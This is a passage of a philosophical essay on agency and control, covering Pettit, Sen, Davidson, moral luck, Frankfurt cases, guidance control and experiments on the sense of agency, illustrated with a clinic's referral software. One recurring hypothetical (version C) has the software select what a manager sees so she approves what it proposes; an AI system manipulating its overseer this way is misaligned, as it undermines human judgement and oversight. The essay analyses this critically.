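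Virtual control is easy to claim because it involves no intervention while things go well. A manager who reads the weekly list and is satisfied leaves the same record in the log as one who never opens it. The two differ only in what they would do if the letters went wrong.

Pettit uses this idea to defend Sen's police example. He assumes that nearly all citizens share the wish not to be mugged, that the police act because of that wish, and that the citizens would force the police to change if they stopped acting on it. If so, the citizens have some control over whether their streets are safe and aren't merely lucky. But the defence depends on those assumptions, and a minority whose wishes the police can safely ignore has no such control.

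Cohen mainly objected that Sen had an "athletic" picture of the good life, in which people do well only by constantly exerting themselves. Pettit's distinctions answer this fairly well, because the unconscious patient's preference is decisive even though he makes no effort. But this answer commits Sen to a kind of freedom that a person can have while doing nothing, and version E is a reason not to treat that freedom as the whole of agency.

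### Power that depends on goodwill

The condition about favour is Pettit's own addition, though he thinks Sen's reasoning supports it. He imagines a ruler, rich from oil, who decides on a whim to spend his income on his poorest subjects. The ruler sets up generous food centres, hires teachers from abroad, subsidises public helicopters and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals in the world. The subjects don't have to accept any of this, so they can eat or go hungry as they prefer. But they have this choice only because the ruler feels like giving it to them, and nothing obliges him to continue.

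Pettit thinks these people are much better off than before but still lack freedom. He allows that the ruler may be very likely to go on giving, so he isn't simply worried that the money will stop. In a second version of the story, the subjects can secure their future by flattering the ruler and his favourites. Pettit finds this repellent and draws an argument from such cases. Suppose the people who have power over a woman interfere with her life because she keeps annoying them. If dependence on favour didn't matter, she could make herself free by learning to flatter them.

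Pettit connects this with an older republican tradition, in which a person is unfree if someone has the power to interfere with her choices at will, even if he never uses it. He calls freedom from such power non-domination. According to Pettit, reformers such as Jeremy Bentham and William Paley replaced this with a weaker idea of freedom as the absence of interference. They wanted the state to consider the freedom of women and servants too, and the weaker idea let it do so without overhauling the law on families and servants, because a servant with a kind master already counted as free. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book* describes Pettit's everyday check for non-domination, the "eyeball test", which a person passes if she can look others in the eye without fear of intimidation or rebuke.

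Moen describes a rival view, associated with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, on which a person is free to do something as long as no one prevents her, even if someone has the power to. Cohen similarly held that a person has access to whatever benefits she actually has, however she came to have them.

On Shepherd's measure, the disagreement is about which circumstances to count. If we count only likely circumstances, the ruler stays generous in nearly all of them, and his subjects get fed nearly every time they try. Pettit wants to count the circumstances in which the ruler changes his mind, however unlikely they are. One reason to side with Pettit is that the ruler decides whether those circumstances arise. A drought might also end the food supply, but subjects have reason to watch what they say around a ruler, because he could stop feeding them if they offend him.

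Pettit is writing about freedom, though, and his conclusion applies only partly to agency. As long as the food lasts, the subjects can do as much as people who grow their own, but they have no say in whether that will still be true next year. If they begin to choose their words and friends to please the ruler, his power is already affecting their choices.

A clinic could depend on its software supplier in the same way. Suppose the company provides a "reject" button that works perfectly, because its owners sincerely believe the manager should have the last word. If they can disable the button remotely whenever they like, she has the last word only as long as they believe this. On Pettit's view, their sincerity doesn't solve the problem. A contract the clinic can enforce would partly solve it, and so would a realistic option of switching suppliers. The manager is similarly dependent in version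 E, where she gets her way only while the company is content for its system to predict her wishes and not someone else's.

But not every power to block the manager is objectionable. In later work, Pettit says a hindrance counts against a person's freedom only if it is not subject to her own will. If the manager had asked the company to block all approvals at night, and could lift the block when she wanted, it would not count against her freedom.

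### Wanting less

If agency is just getting what one wants, a person can gain agency by wanting less. Berlin raised this objection to the Stoics in his discussion of the "inner citadel," and it also applies to any account that measures agency by how far people achieve their aims.

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fox to explain what he called adaptive preferences. The fox's desire changes without his noticing, because the grapes are out of reach, whereas a Stoic in training might deliberately try to stop wanting them. The fox would now say that he is missing nothing, but he has gained no power over the grapes.

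Sen gives the example of a disabled man who can't move about freely. He may have resigned himself to this, and so be content and take pleasure in small things. If we judge how he is doing by his happiness or satisfied desires, we will overlook that he can't get around.

Sen made this point against utilitarians, but it is also a problem for his own idea of agency. *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets* argues that a measure based on achieving one's goals is as vulnerable to adaptation as one based on satisfied desires, and illustrates the problem using survey data on the educational and occupational aspirations of young people in Britain. On a measure of goal achievement, a girl who aims for the only job that anyone on her street has ever had, and gets it, would score as well as a girl who considered twenty careers and got her first choice.

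Counting people's resources and ignoring their goals doesn't avoid this problem either. In Alkire's example, two people own the same amount of land and the same tools. One loves farming and hopes to die on the land, while the other longs to play the guitar in the city but stays because his parents are old. They have equal resources, but only the first can lead the working life she wants.

Pettit considers a person's preferences and also the options they don't choose. Suppose a prisoner learns to prefer prison to being at large. He now has what he prefers, but he would still be in prison if he preferred to leave, so his preference still isn't decisive. Adapting has made him content without giving him any control. Likewise, the fox still couldn't have the grapes if he wanted them.

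Sen had used the same idea against standard economic theory. In that theory, a shopper loses nothing if everything disappears from the shelves except the things she was going to buy. Sen replies that she has lost the freedom to choose, even if she buys the same things. He writes *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from a set of options *S*. If the set shrinks to *T* and she still gets *x*, she has *x*/*T*, which may be worth less to her.

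This affects what counts as rational. Economists commonly assume that someone who picks *x* from a set will also pick *x* from any smaller set that still contains it. In Sen's counterexample, a newspaper reader chooses *The Times* when every paper is on sale. If the government then banned all the others and insisted that people read only the "authentic" stories in *The Times*, he might read no paper at all. That would break the rule, because he could have gone without a paper before the ban and preferred *The Times*. But it wouldn't be irrational if reading a paper by choice differs from reading the only one the government permits.

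Requiring that the other options be open resolves the cases of the prisoner and the fox, but not that of the girl who took the local job, if other careers were open to her and she had never learned to want them. If she had wanted to be an engineer, she could have become one, so her preference decided the outcome. Version C of the clinic case is similar, because the letter follows the manager's decision even though the system steered that decision.

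Pettit can still object to version C, because he counts manipulating someone's will as a way of interfering with her. But that objection concerns what happened to her judgement, not any loss of power over the letter. The article on young people's aspirations similarly proposes assessing the options people had when they formed their goals, as well as the options they have for pursuing them. Both approaches make the outcome-control account more plausible by adding a condition about judgement and choice.

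### Control by degrees

Epictetus would have objected more simply that nobody fully controls an outcome, because letters can go astray and surgeons can fall ill. If agency is control over outcomes, it seems nobody is an agent.

The objection works only if control has to be complete, and Shepherd gives good reasons to think it doesn't. The best free-throw shooters in basketball miss between 5 and 10 percent of their shots in games, and it would be odd to say they have no control over the ball. People also occasionally stumble over a familiar word or trip while walking. If control had to be what Shepherd calls "failproof", nobody would control even their own speaking or walking.

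He also discusses a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Sol has to press one of two keys. Each key contains a random device that sometimes stops it from going all the way down, however hard he presses. Sol never has complete control over whether the key goes down, but when it does, he is the one who pressed it. Limiting agency to how we respond wouldn't give Epictetus complete control either, since drink and delusion can interfere with judgement.

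A drawback of this reply is that agency over outcomes then decreases gradually, with no obvious cutoff. Shepherd thinks it sounds odd to say that an undergraduate has voluntary control over getting a doctorate, because too many uncertain steps lie in between. By the same reasoning, the manager in version A has a great deal of control over whether the letter goes out, less over whether the surgeon sees the patient this month, and very little over whether the patient's back gets better. Whether she "controls the outcome" therefore depends on which outcome is in question.

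A success rate can also mislead because it doesn't show when the failures happen. A "reject" button that works 99 percent of the time might fail only on Monday mornings, when most of the referrals arrive. Someone still has to decide which circumstances matter. Pettit faces a similar question about freedom. He accepts that the openness of other options and independence from favour both come in degrees, and he leaves it to judgement or stipulation how much dependence is too much.

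An advantage of treating control as a success rate is that an agent can still have control when an attempt fails by chance. A player who makes 90 percent of her free throws has the same skill on the throw she misses. If agency lies in the power to bring things about, a manager whose letter gets lost in the post is as much an agent as one whose letter arrives. Whether she deserves the same credit is a separate question about moral luck.

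## Whether the line can be drawn at choice

A Stoic who admits that drink or delusion can interfere with judgement might still say that agency ends at choice, because a person's choice is closer to her than a letter she has posted, and everything after the choice depends partly on the world. But this works only if there is a natural point where her action stops, and if the reason for excluding outcomes doesn't also exclude choices.

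### Where an action ends

Davidson (2001) argues in *Essays on Actions and Events* that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." His example is a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. She moves her hand, which empties the vial, and the poison kills him. Davidson thinks she performs only one action, because once she has moved her hand, she doesn't have to do anything else for the king to die. In his view, "moving her hand", "emptying the vial" and "killing the king" describe the same event and differ in which of its effects they mention. He borrows Joel Feinberg's comparison of an action to an accordion, which stays the same instrument however far someone stretches it.

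Davidson's sentence "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature" sounds like Epictetus, but the argument behind it doesn't support Epictetus's division between what is up to us and what isn't. If a queen kills the king by moving her hand, and the killing and the movement are the same event, then the killing is as much her doing as the movement. Davidson added a note in 1979 warning that the sentence misleads people who read it out of context. An effect can also be the queen's doing without her intending it, just as a person who turns on a light can alert a burglar without meaning to.

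In version A of the clinic case, then, pressing the button and referring the patient are the same action. In version B, the manager's approval doesn't cause the letter to be sent, so "sending the letter" doesn't describe anything she did.

Davidson's view oddly implies that the queen has killed the king while he is still alive. Even if he takes a week to die, the killing took no longer than the movement of her hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action also describes a rival view, on which the movement generates a separate action that has the consequences among its parts. Neither view gives a reason to limit what an agent does to movements of the body.

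In *Action and Trying*, McGinn considers whether Davidson should have drawn the line before bodily movement. A physiotherapist asks a paralysed patient to move her arm. She tries, but it doesn't move, much as a weight doesn't move when it is too heavy to lift. McGinn also asks what counts as the body if an arm is partly prosthetic. These examples suggest that all anyone ever does is try, and that even the movement of an arm is a consequence of trying.

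That would put agency back in the will. But McGinn then points out that people mostly don't try to move their bodies. A footballer tries to score, thinking about the goal and the goalkeeper while her brain controls her leg. If the manager's basic action is trying, she is trying to get a patient to the right specialist, and nobody can describe that without mentioning the world outside her. Drugs can also interfere with trying, as they can with judgement.

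Other philosophers draw the boundary further out. Leiter, in *Two different pictures of how we are related to the world*, quotes Frederick Stoutland's account of Anscombe, on which walking and hammering are single activities that extend beyond the body, rather than bodily movements plus the events they cause. Nobody can walk, for instance, without a surface that acts on her too. In the comments, Jimmy Doyle objected with the example of a man skiing at night on luminous skis. If someone asks what is making the glowing things move, "the leg-movements of a man you can't see" seems a perfectly good answer. John Schwenkler replied that Anscombe, as Stoutland reads her, could accept this, because she denied only that acting is primarily a matter of causing events outside the body.

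Some of what people do involves no movement. Hornsby (2004) describes someone who decides not to take a chocolate and someone who lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed, in *Agency and Actions*. Both do something intentionally, but there is no event that counts as their doing it. A woman who wants revenge on a producer can spoil his show by drugging the lead performer or by not turning up, and her wish for revenge explains either one. Suppose the clinic sent every letter after 24 hours unless the manager objected. If she read a record, agreed with the proposal and went to lunch, she would have let the referral through intentionally without pressing anything.

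So actions have no natural boundary at choice or at the edge of the body. Someone who draws the line at choice could still argue that people can't fairly be held responsible for anything that comes after it.

### From results to an extensionless point

Many people find it obvious that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control. If a woman steps on a man's toes because someone pushed her, he stops blaming her when he learns about the push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) calls the general idea the control principle: we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that we shouldn't assess two people differently if they differ only in things beyond their control.

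Everyday judgements often break this rule. Two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in front of the car. Two people try to shoot someone dead, and one fails because the victim trips. Most people blame the driver who hits the child more than the other driver, and the law in many places punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in a pair of 1976 articles, and Williams named it moral luck.

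Adam Smith had already proposed judging people by their intentions. On this view, the two gunmen are equally guilty because they intended the same thing. This is the moral version of drawing the line at choice. Nagel argued that anyone who defends it with the control principle will have to keep moving the line further back. Khoury's *Moral Luck* sets out the steps.

The principle excludes resultant luck, which is luck in how things turn out, and leaves intentions. But the intentions people form depend on the situations they meet, which is circumstantial luck. Suppose two judges are equally willing to take a bribe, but only one is ever offered money. Only that judge forms a corrupt intention. Nagel's example is a German who collaborated with the Nazis but would have lived harmlessly if his firm had transferred him to Argentina in 1929.

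Drawing the line at character instead of choice still leaves room for luck. Both judges have the same disposition to take bribes, so perhaps they are equally bad, but people get their dispositions from genes, parents and surroundings they didn't choose. Nagel calls this constitutive luck.

Luck remains even if we hold a person responsible only for the bare act of will with which she responds to her character, and not for the character itself. Acts of will also have causes, which eventually lie outside the person. This is causal luck, which Nagel thought was essentially the old problem of free will. Khoury reads him as saying that the problem remains even if determinism is false, because factors outside people's control would still influence everything they do.

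The principle that people should be judged only for what they control was meant to keep luck in results from affecting how we judge their choices. Applied consistently, it also rules out judging the choices, because they too depend on factors outside the person's control. Nagel writes that the area of genuine agency then seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

Nagel moves quickly between agency and blame, and one could object to that move. A manager whom nobody can fairly blame may still have read a record and made a decision, so the manager's agency is more than an extensionless point. But someone who excluded outcomes from agency because they depend on outside factors can't make this objection, since choices depend on outside factors too.

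### What philosophers say in reply

Some philosophers deny that luck affects blame and try to explain why it seems to. One explanation is that we rarely know how committed a would-be killer was, and a completed murder suggests a serious plan. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery partly support this. When participants compared two cases that differed only in outcome, they tended to blame both agents equally. When each participant saw only one case, those who saw the harmful outcome gave more blame, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. Treating outcomes as evidence explains away resultant luck fairly well, but it doesn't help with constitutive luck, because we don't use someone's character as evidence of something deeper that we blame her for instead.

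Michael Zimmerman accepts the control principle and nearly all of its implications. He separates how much a person is responsible for from how responsible she is. On his view, the driver who hits the child is responsible for a death and the other driver isn't, but they are responsible to the same degree. The judge who was never offered a bribe is as guilty as the one who took one, because he would freely have taken it if offered. This view has a consequence that is very hard to accept. As Khoury notes, for almost any act, good or bad, there are circumstances in which a given person would freely have done it, so everyone is both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy.

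Others reject the control principle. Michael Moore argues that people confuse it with a more sensible one, that nobody should get credit or blame for freak events. A gunman who hits his target on a calm day isn't lucky in any ordinary sense, even though he didn't control the wind. Margaret Urban Walker argues that a world run on the control principle would be bad to live in, because people who answered only for what they controlled would have no reason to help repair harm they didn't control.

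Many philosophers want to accept luck in character but reject luck in results. They then have to say where results begin, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says is not easy. Results might include everything after an intention is complete, or everything after it begins to form. Robert Hartman challenges this position with three assassins who have the same plan. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman argues that if a sneeze can make Sneezy less blameworthy than Off-Target, a bird can make Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. Critics answer that Sneezy and Off-Target seem equally to blame, in which case the comparison doesn't support his conclusion.

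David Enoch gives defenders of choice a more useful reason to assess choices separately from outcomes, one that doesn't require choices to be free of luck. When a basketball coach decides who takes the last shot of a tied game, we can judge whether she chose sensibly given what she knew, regardless of whether the ball goes in. Luck still affects her choice, since she didn't choose her players or her own talent for judging them. A clinic can judge its manager's referrals in the same way.

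The most important reply for the rest of the argument comes from compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if everything they do has prior causes. They hold that a factor outside a person's control excuses her if it takes away her capacity to act on good reasons, as a seizure does, but not if it gives her that capacity, as a decent education does.

### A locked room and a man named Black

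Even if control doesn't require control over one's causes, it might still require an alternative. John Locke gave an early reason to doubt this in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). In his example, someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in. The man wakes to find a person he has longed to see, and he gladly stays, not knowing that he can't leave. Locke held that the man stays voluntarily, though he isn't at liberty to go, because he prefers to stay and the lock plays no part in that preference.

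The man in the room could still have decided to leave and walked to the door. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt tried to remove even that alternative. He argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. One of his examples is a man who receives a threat but does what it demands for reasons of his own. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains that this example wasn't decisive because the man could have defied the threat, though with severe consequences.

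Frankfurt described a man named Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and if it becomes clear that Jones will decide to do something else, Black will make him decide on, and perform, the action Black wants. But Jones decides on that action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have decided or done otherwise. Yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black played no part in what happened.

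Uzquiano sets out a common objection in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*. Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to decide differently, such as a moment of hesitation or a pattern in his brain. Jones could have given that sign, so he did have an alternative, if only a "flicker of freedom". Defenders of Frankfurt answer that an involuntary flicker isn't the kind of alternative that could make Jones responsible for a murder.

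David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a more difficult problem. If the early sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the story assumes determinism, which many of Frankfurt's opponents think rules out responsibility anyway. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise after giving the sign. Alfred Mele and David Robb responded in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) with a story that needs no sign. A hidden process in a man's brain will make him decide to steal a car at a certain moment unless he decides to on his own at that moment, which he does. Some still doubt that any such story helps. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Kadri Vihvelin, herself a compatibilist, argues that someone who starts from the common-sense principle has no good reason to give it up on hearing about Jones.

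Even so, the case counts against the outcome-control account, because Jones could not have changed the outcome, yet it is hard to believe that he did nothing.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that responsibility doesn't require control, meaning the power to do otherwise. In a 1998 book with the same main title, he and Mark Ravizza instead distinguished two kinds of control. Regulative control is the power to do one thing or another. Guidance control is the kind that Jones has. In their example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls, and she steers it to the right. If she had tried to go left, her instructor would have taken over and steered right. Sally has guidance control because she steers the car herself, but she lacks regulative control because she couldn't have made it go anywhere else.

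On their theory, a person has guidance control of an action if the mechanism that produces it is her own and responds moderately to reasons. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or habit.

To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we keep it fixed and change the reasons. If the manager in version A approves the referral after thinking it over, we imagine her thinking in the same way about a patient whose scan is clear, or who has a clotting disorder, or who has said he will never agree to surgery. Fischer and Ravizza don't require her to act correctly every time, because weak-willed people are responsible for what they do. But one success isn't enough, since a manager who would reject a referral only if the patient's surname began with Q isn't responding to reasons in any way we could recognise.

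Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to set a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The manager must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. If she counts a mild clotting disorder as a reason against surgery, she should count a severe one too. She also needs to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise, but only in at least one imagined case. They argue that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any.

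This explains what is right about Frankfurt's case. When we test Jones's deliberation, we leave Black out because he isn't part of the process that produced the decision. That process would have responded to different reasons, even though Jones could not have decided otherwise.

The mechanism must also be the person's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see her choices as affecting the world, accept that others can fairly praise or blame her for them, and base this view of herself on appropriate evidence. Most people come to see themselves this way as children, when their parents begin to hold them responsible for what they do. Ownership therefore depends on a person's history as well as her present state.

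Fischer and Ravizza extend guidance control to consequences by adding a second stage. Besides the process inside the person responding to reasons, the process outside her has to respond to how she moves her body. In their example, Betty sets off explosives in a glacier, and the avalanche crushes an enemy fortress. Unknown to her, the ice was already eroding, and a natural avalanche would have crushed the fortress at the same moment if she had done nothing. The result was inevitable, but it came about through her explosion. If we hold that process fixed and leave out the erosion, the fortress would have survived had she moved differently, so she is responsible for its destruction.

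In version B, the software sends the letter without using the manager's decision, so she has no guidance control over it. But suppose her approval does send the letter, and the software would have sent it as a backup if she had pressed "reject". When she approves, she sends the letter and, like Betty, has guidance control over it. By the test in the clinic table she had no control, because the letter would have been sent even if she had rejected it. Guidance control seems the better guide to whether she is answerable for what she approved. But it is a poor guide to whether she can protect a patient, because with the backup in place she can be to blame for a letter she had no power to stop. The idea of meaningful human control over AI systems builds on guidance control and so has the same problem.

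### The manipulated agent

The most serious objection is that someone could build a responsive mechanism into another person. Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who manipulate a man named Plum so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill someone. Plum responds to reasons, since he would hold back if the killing were likely to have bad enough consequences for him, but he hardly seems responsible.

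Fischer and Ravizza can answer that the mechanism isn't Plum's own, because he never took responsibility for reasoning that way. The critic can then suppose that the neuroscientists implanted that attitude too. Fischer and Ravizza reply that an implanted attitude isn't based on evidence in the right way, which seems a fair answer to this case. Alfred Mele gives a harder case, in which a goddess, Diana, designs a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie has an ordinary childhood and takes responsibility for himself as other people do. Fischer accepts that Ernie is responsible, because an ordinary couple could have conceived the same child in the same world without any plan, and Diana's plan doesn't change how Ernie thinks.

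That is plausible if the designer leaves Ernie alone after the beginning. But in version C, the system is still selecting what the manager sees as she decides. Nobody has tampered with her deliberation, which responds well to whatever is on the screen, so guidance control appears intact. Fischer and Ravizza could say that her ignorance excuses her, since they treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility. Or they could count the screen as part of the mechanism. That wider mechanism would lead her to approve even if the hidden note contained a strong reason not to, so it doesn't respond to the reasons that matter. The wider reading fits the clinic better, because the screen is her only way of finding out about the patient. But Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for where a mechanism ends, so they face a problem about where a decision begins, much like the earlier one about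 where an action ends.

Complete control, then, can't justify drawing the line at choice, at the body or at the outcome. The response-choice account can still hold that how a person reaches a decision matters in its own right, but not on the ground that outside events can't affect decisions. The outcome-control account can still focus on what a person's decisions change, but it has to explain how Jones and Betty did anything.

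Shepherd's success rates give the outcome-control account a way to measure degrees of control. The response-choice account needs one too, and guidance control supplies only part of it. Mele describes an agoraphobic man who hasn't left his house for years. He misses his daughter's wedding next door, but he would run outside if the house were on fire. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, one imagined case in which he leaves is enough for his staying at home to count as under his control. It seems more accurate to say that he has a little control over it, and that he would have more if he could also leave for a wedding.

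## What people experience and value as their own agency

Frankfurt's Jones feels that he is making up his own mind, and he would feel the same if Black were not waiting to intervene. Philosophers treat that feeling as a detail of the story, but psychologists have studied it directly. They and some economists have also measured what people will pay to decide for themselves, and how people fare when they can't affect what happens to them.

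### Measuring the feeling

The sense of agency is a person's experience of controlling her actions and, through them, events in the world. Someone who flips a switch normally feels that she turned on the light. She doesn't feel this if the light comes on by itself as she walks past.

The best-known explanation is the comparator model, which grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the person will see, hear and feel, and compares this prediction with the actual feedback. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the result. If she turns a knob and the expected click doesn't come, that feeling weakens. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, notes that effort, emotion and social setting also affect the feeling, so the comparison is only part of the explanation.

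Feedback can match a prediction by coincidence. In a 2004 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, participants looked in a mirror while someone hidden behind them put his arms where theirs would normally be. Participants who heard an instruction before each movement of those arms reported more control over them than participants who heard nothing, although neither group had any. Version B of the clinic case, in which the letter goes out whatever the manager decides, could produce the same mistake. If she approves a referral, the letter goes out as she predicted, and she will probably feel that she sent it.

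The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it, but participants may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, and *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* adds that reflecting on the feeling may change it. Researchers also distinguish a basic feeling of agency from a considered judgement about who did what. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* uses the example of a firing squad member to show the difference between knowing one's act and knowing its result. He may doubt that his bullet hit the prisoner, or that his rifle held a real bullet, but he knows whether he pulled the trigger.

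Many researchers use an effect called intentional binding to avoid relying on what people say about their own agency. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a key when they liked and played a tone a quarter of a second later. People used a clock on a screen to report the time of the press or the tone. They judged the press to be about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier than when each happened alone, so the two seemed closer together. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart.

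It is unclear how much this effect has to do with agency. Kong cites studies that trace binding to other factors, such as how predictable the second event is or whether the first seems to cause it. In one, by Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019), people in virtual reality showed binding when they only watched a hand press a button. Binding also often doesn't correlate with the sense of agency the same people report, so at least one of the two measures probably reflects something else.

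### Acting under orders

Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) used binding to study coercion. They put volunteers in pairs who took turns as agent and victim. The agent could press one key to earn a small sum by harming the victim, or another key that did no harm. In one group the harmful key took money from the victim, and in another it gave her a painful but tolerable electric shock. On some trials the agent chose freely, and on others the experimenter told her which key to press. A tone followed each press, and the agent estimated the delay. Agents gave longer estimates under orders than when they chose freely, which the researchers interpreted as a weaker sense of agency.

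An order adds an event to the trial, which might itself have affected how people judged time. A follow-up, *Only giving orders?*, presents evidence against that explanation. Agents again gave shorter estimates when they chose freely, and whether the press led to a shock made no difference. The study also tested the people giving the orders, who judged the delay between their own keypress and the tone. Their estimates were about the same whether they gave an order or left the agent free to choose. They did not seem to gain the sense of agency that the agents lost by obeying.

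In all these trials, the agent's key press caused or withheld the shock as reliably under orders as without them. So if binding measures agency at all, it is sensitive to how the agent came to press the key as well as to what the key does. This gives the response-choice account some support as a description of experience, but it doesn't excuse anyone who acts under orders. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* raises the legal question of a worker who breaks rules because a manager told him to. A court could accept that he felt little agency and still hold that he should have refused.

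### Kong's three levels

Kong thinks that the coercion experiments are among the few exceptions to a general neglect of decisions. She divides the sense of agency into three levels:

- Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, whether or not any movement follows.
- Action-level agency is the experience of starting and controlling a movement of one's body.
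- Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing something outside it.

In her assessment, researchers have mostly studied the sense of agency over outcomes, have paid moderate attention to movements, and have almost ignored decisions. Experimenters usually have people press buttons and hear tones, and they treat the decision as an input to the action. But people can also decide not to act, or change their minds before they move, and feel that they did this themselves. Some people with schizophrenia experience thoughts as if someone else had put them there, which suggests that people can lose the sense of agency even over a purely mental event.

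Kong's paper is a conceptual analysis and reports no new experiment. It proposes five tests:

1. Researchers would use magnetic or electrical stimulation to disrupt areas at the front of the brain while people commit to one of two options. Kong predicts that this will weaken their sense of having decided and leave the other two levels mostly intact.
2. People would compare choices they made unaided with choices they made after an AI system strongly suggested an option. She predicts lower ratings for the decision and no change for the outcome.
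3. Brain recordings would show whether signs of commitment go with a stronger sense of having decided.
4. People would choose between two options silently and without moving, to see whether they still report a sense of agency.
5. People would have to reverse an intention abruptly, which Kong expects to weaken their sense of controlling the action and its effects as well.

Some evidence already supports the fourth. Kong cites a 2021 study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues in which participants reported a similar sense of agency whether they believed a movement or a particular thought had triggered a sound.

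The second test is the closest to version C, in which the system selects what the manager sees so that she wants what it proposes. Kong's contrast between who pressed the button and who formed the intention fits that version well. But Kong's test measures how people feel about a decision after a suggestion they can see. The manager in C sees only a patient's record with the worst pain scores at the top, so she could rate her sense of having decided as high as ever. Lower ratings in the experiment would show that people notice some kinds of influence, but unchanged ratings could mean either that the influence is harmless or that it is too well hidden for anyone to notice.

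### Feeling in control without having it

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer gave the classic demonstration that people can feel control they don't have. She sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers, letting some choose their ticket and handing one to the others. Later she asked them what price they would sell their tickets for. Those handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and those who chose asked for $8.67, though choosing did not improve the odds.

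Later experiments with real stakes have cast doubt on how general the effect is. In *Click'n'Roll* (2016), Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto tested the effects of control over which gamble people faced and over how it was resolved. Neither kind of control affected what participants chose or how likely they thought they were to win. Langer's workers may partly have grown attached to the tickets they had picked, which is different from believing that picking them improved their chances.

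Langer could call the office workers' feeling of control an illusion only because she already knew that choosing a ticket doesn't affect the draw, which she couldn't have learned from their reports. Similarly, researchers can use experiments to establish when people feel like agents, but to judge whether that feeling is correct, they first have to say what agency is. The two accounts differ on what agency is, so a survey of people's feelings can't settle which account is right.

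Giving people a little real control can also greatly affect what they accept. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had done on a maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

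A second study with 816 people varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47 percent chose the model. That rose to 71 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with a limit of 5, and 68 percent with a limit of 2. The differences between the three limits are well within chance. Participants who could move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.33 on average. The researchers conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more of it.

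In these studies the result was good for everyone, because the model was better than the participants and those who used it earned more. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. A software company could exploit this finding. If it let the clinic's manager change a referral's urgency by one grade, she might feel much happier with a system that still sent every patient to the surgeon.

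A result from the first study also bears on version C. One group saw the model's forecast for each student before entering their own. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with 18.66 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the first group anchored on what they saw. The model had a large influence on their forecasts even though they had complete control over what they entered. Here the influence made them more accurate, but people with the same control could have anchored on a bad forecast.

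### Paying to decide

People may want to make a decision themselves because they expect to choose better than someone else would, or because they want the decision to be theirs. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised a game to separate these motives. One player, the principal, can keep a decision or delegate it to another, the agent. Whoever makes the decision chooses between two projects and pays for effort, which sets the chance of success. The principal also states the minimum effort the agent must make for her to delegate. At that minimum, keeping the decision and delegating it should be worth the same to her.

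In the second part, she values two gambles, neither of which involves a decision. Without telling her, the experimenters copied one gamble's odds and payoffs from her own decision and the other's from delegation at exactly the level she named. If she cares only about the payoffs, including the other player's, she should value the two gambles equally.

*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) gives the example of a principal who would choose a 50 percent chance of success herself, but would delegate to an agent who chose at least 40 percent. This minimum implies that she values deciding herself and delegating at 40 percent equally. Later, she would accept 140 points in place of the first gamble but would want 160 for the second. Making the decision herself must therefore be worth 20 points to her, a seventh of the value of the first gamble.

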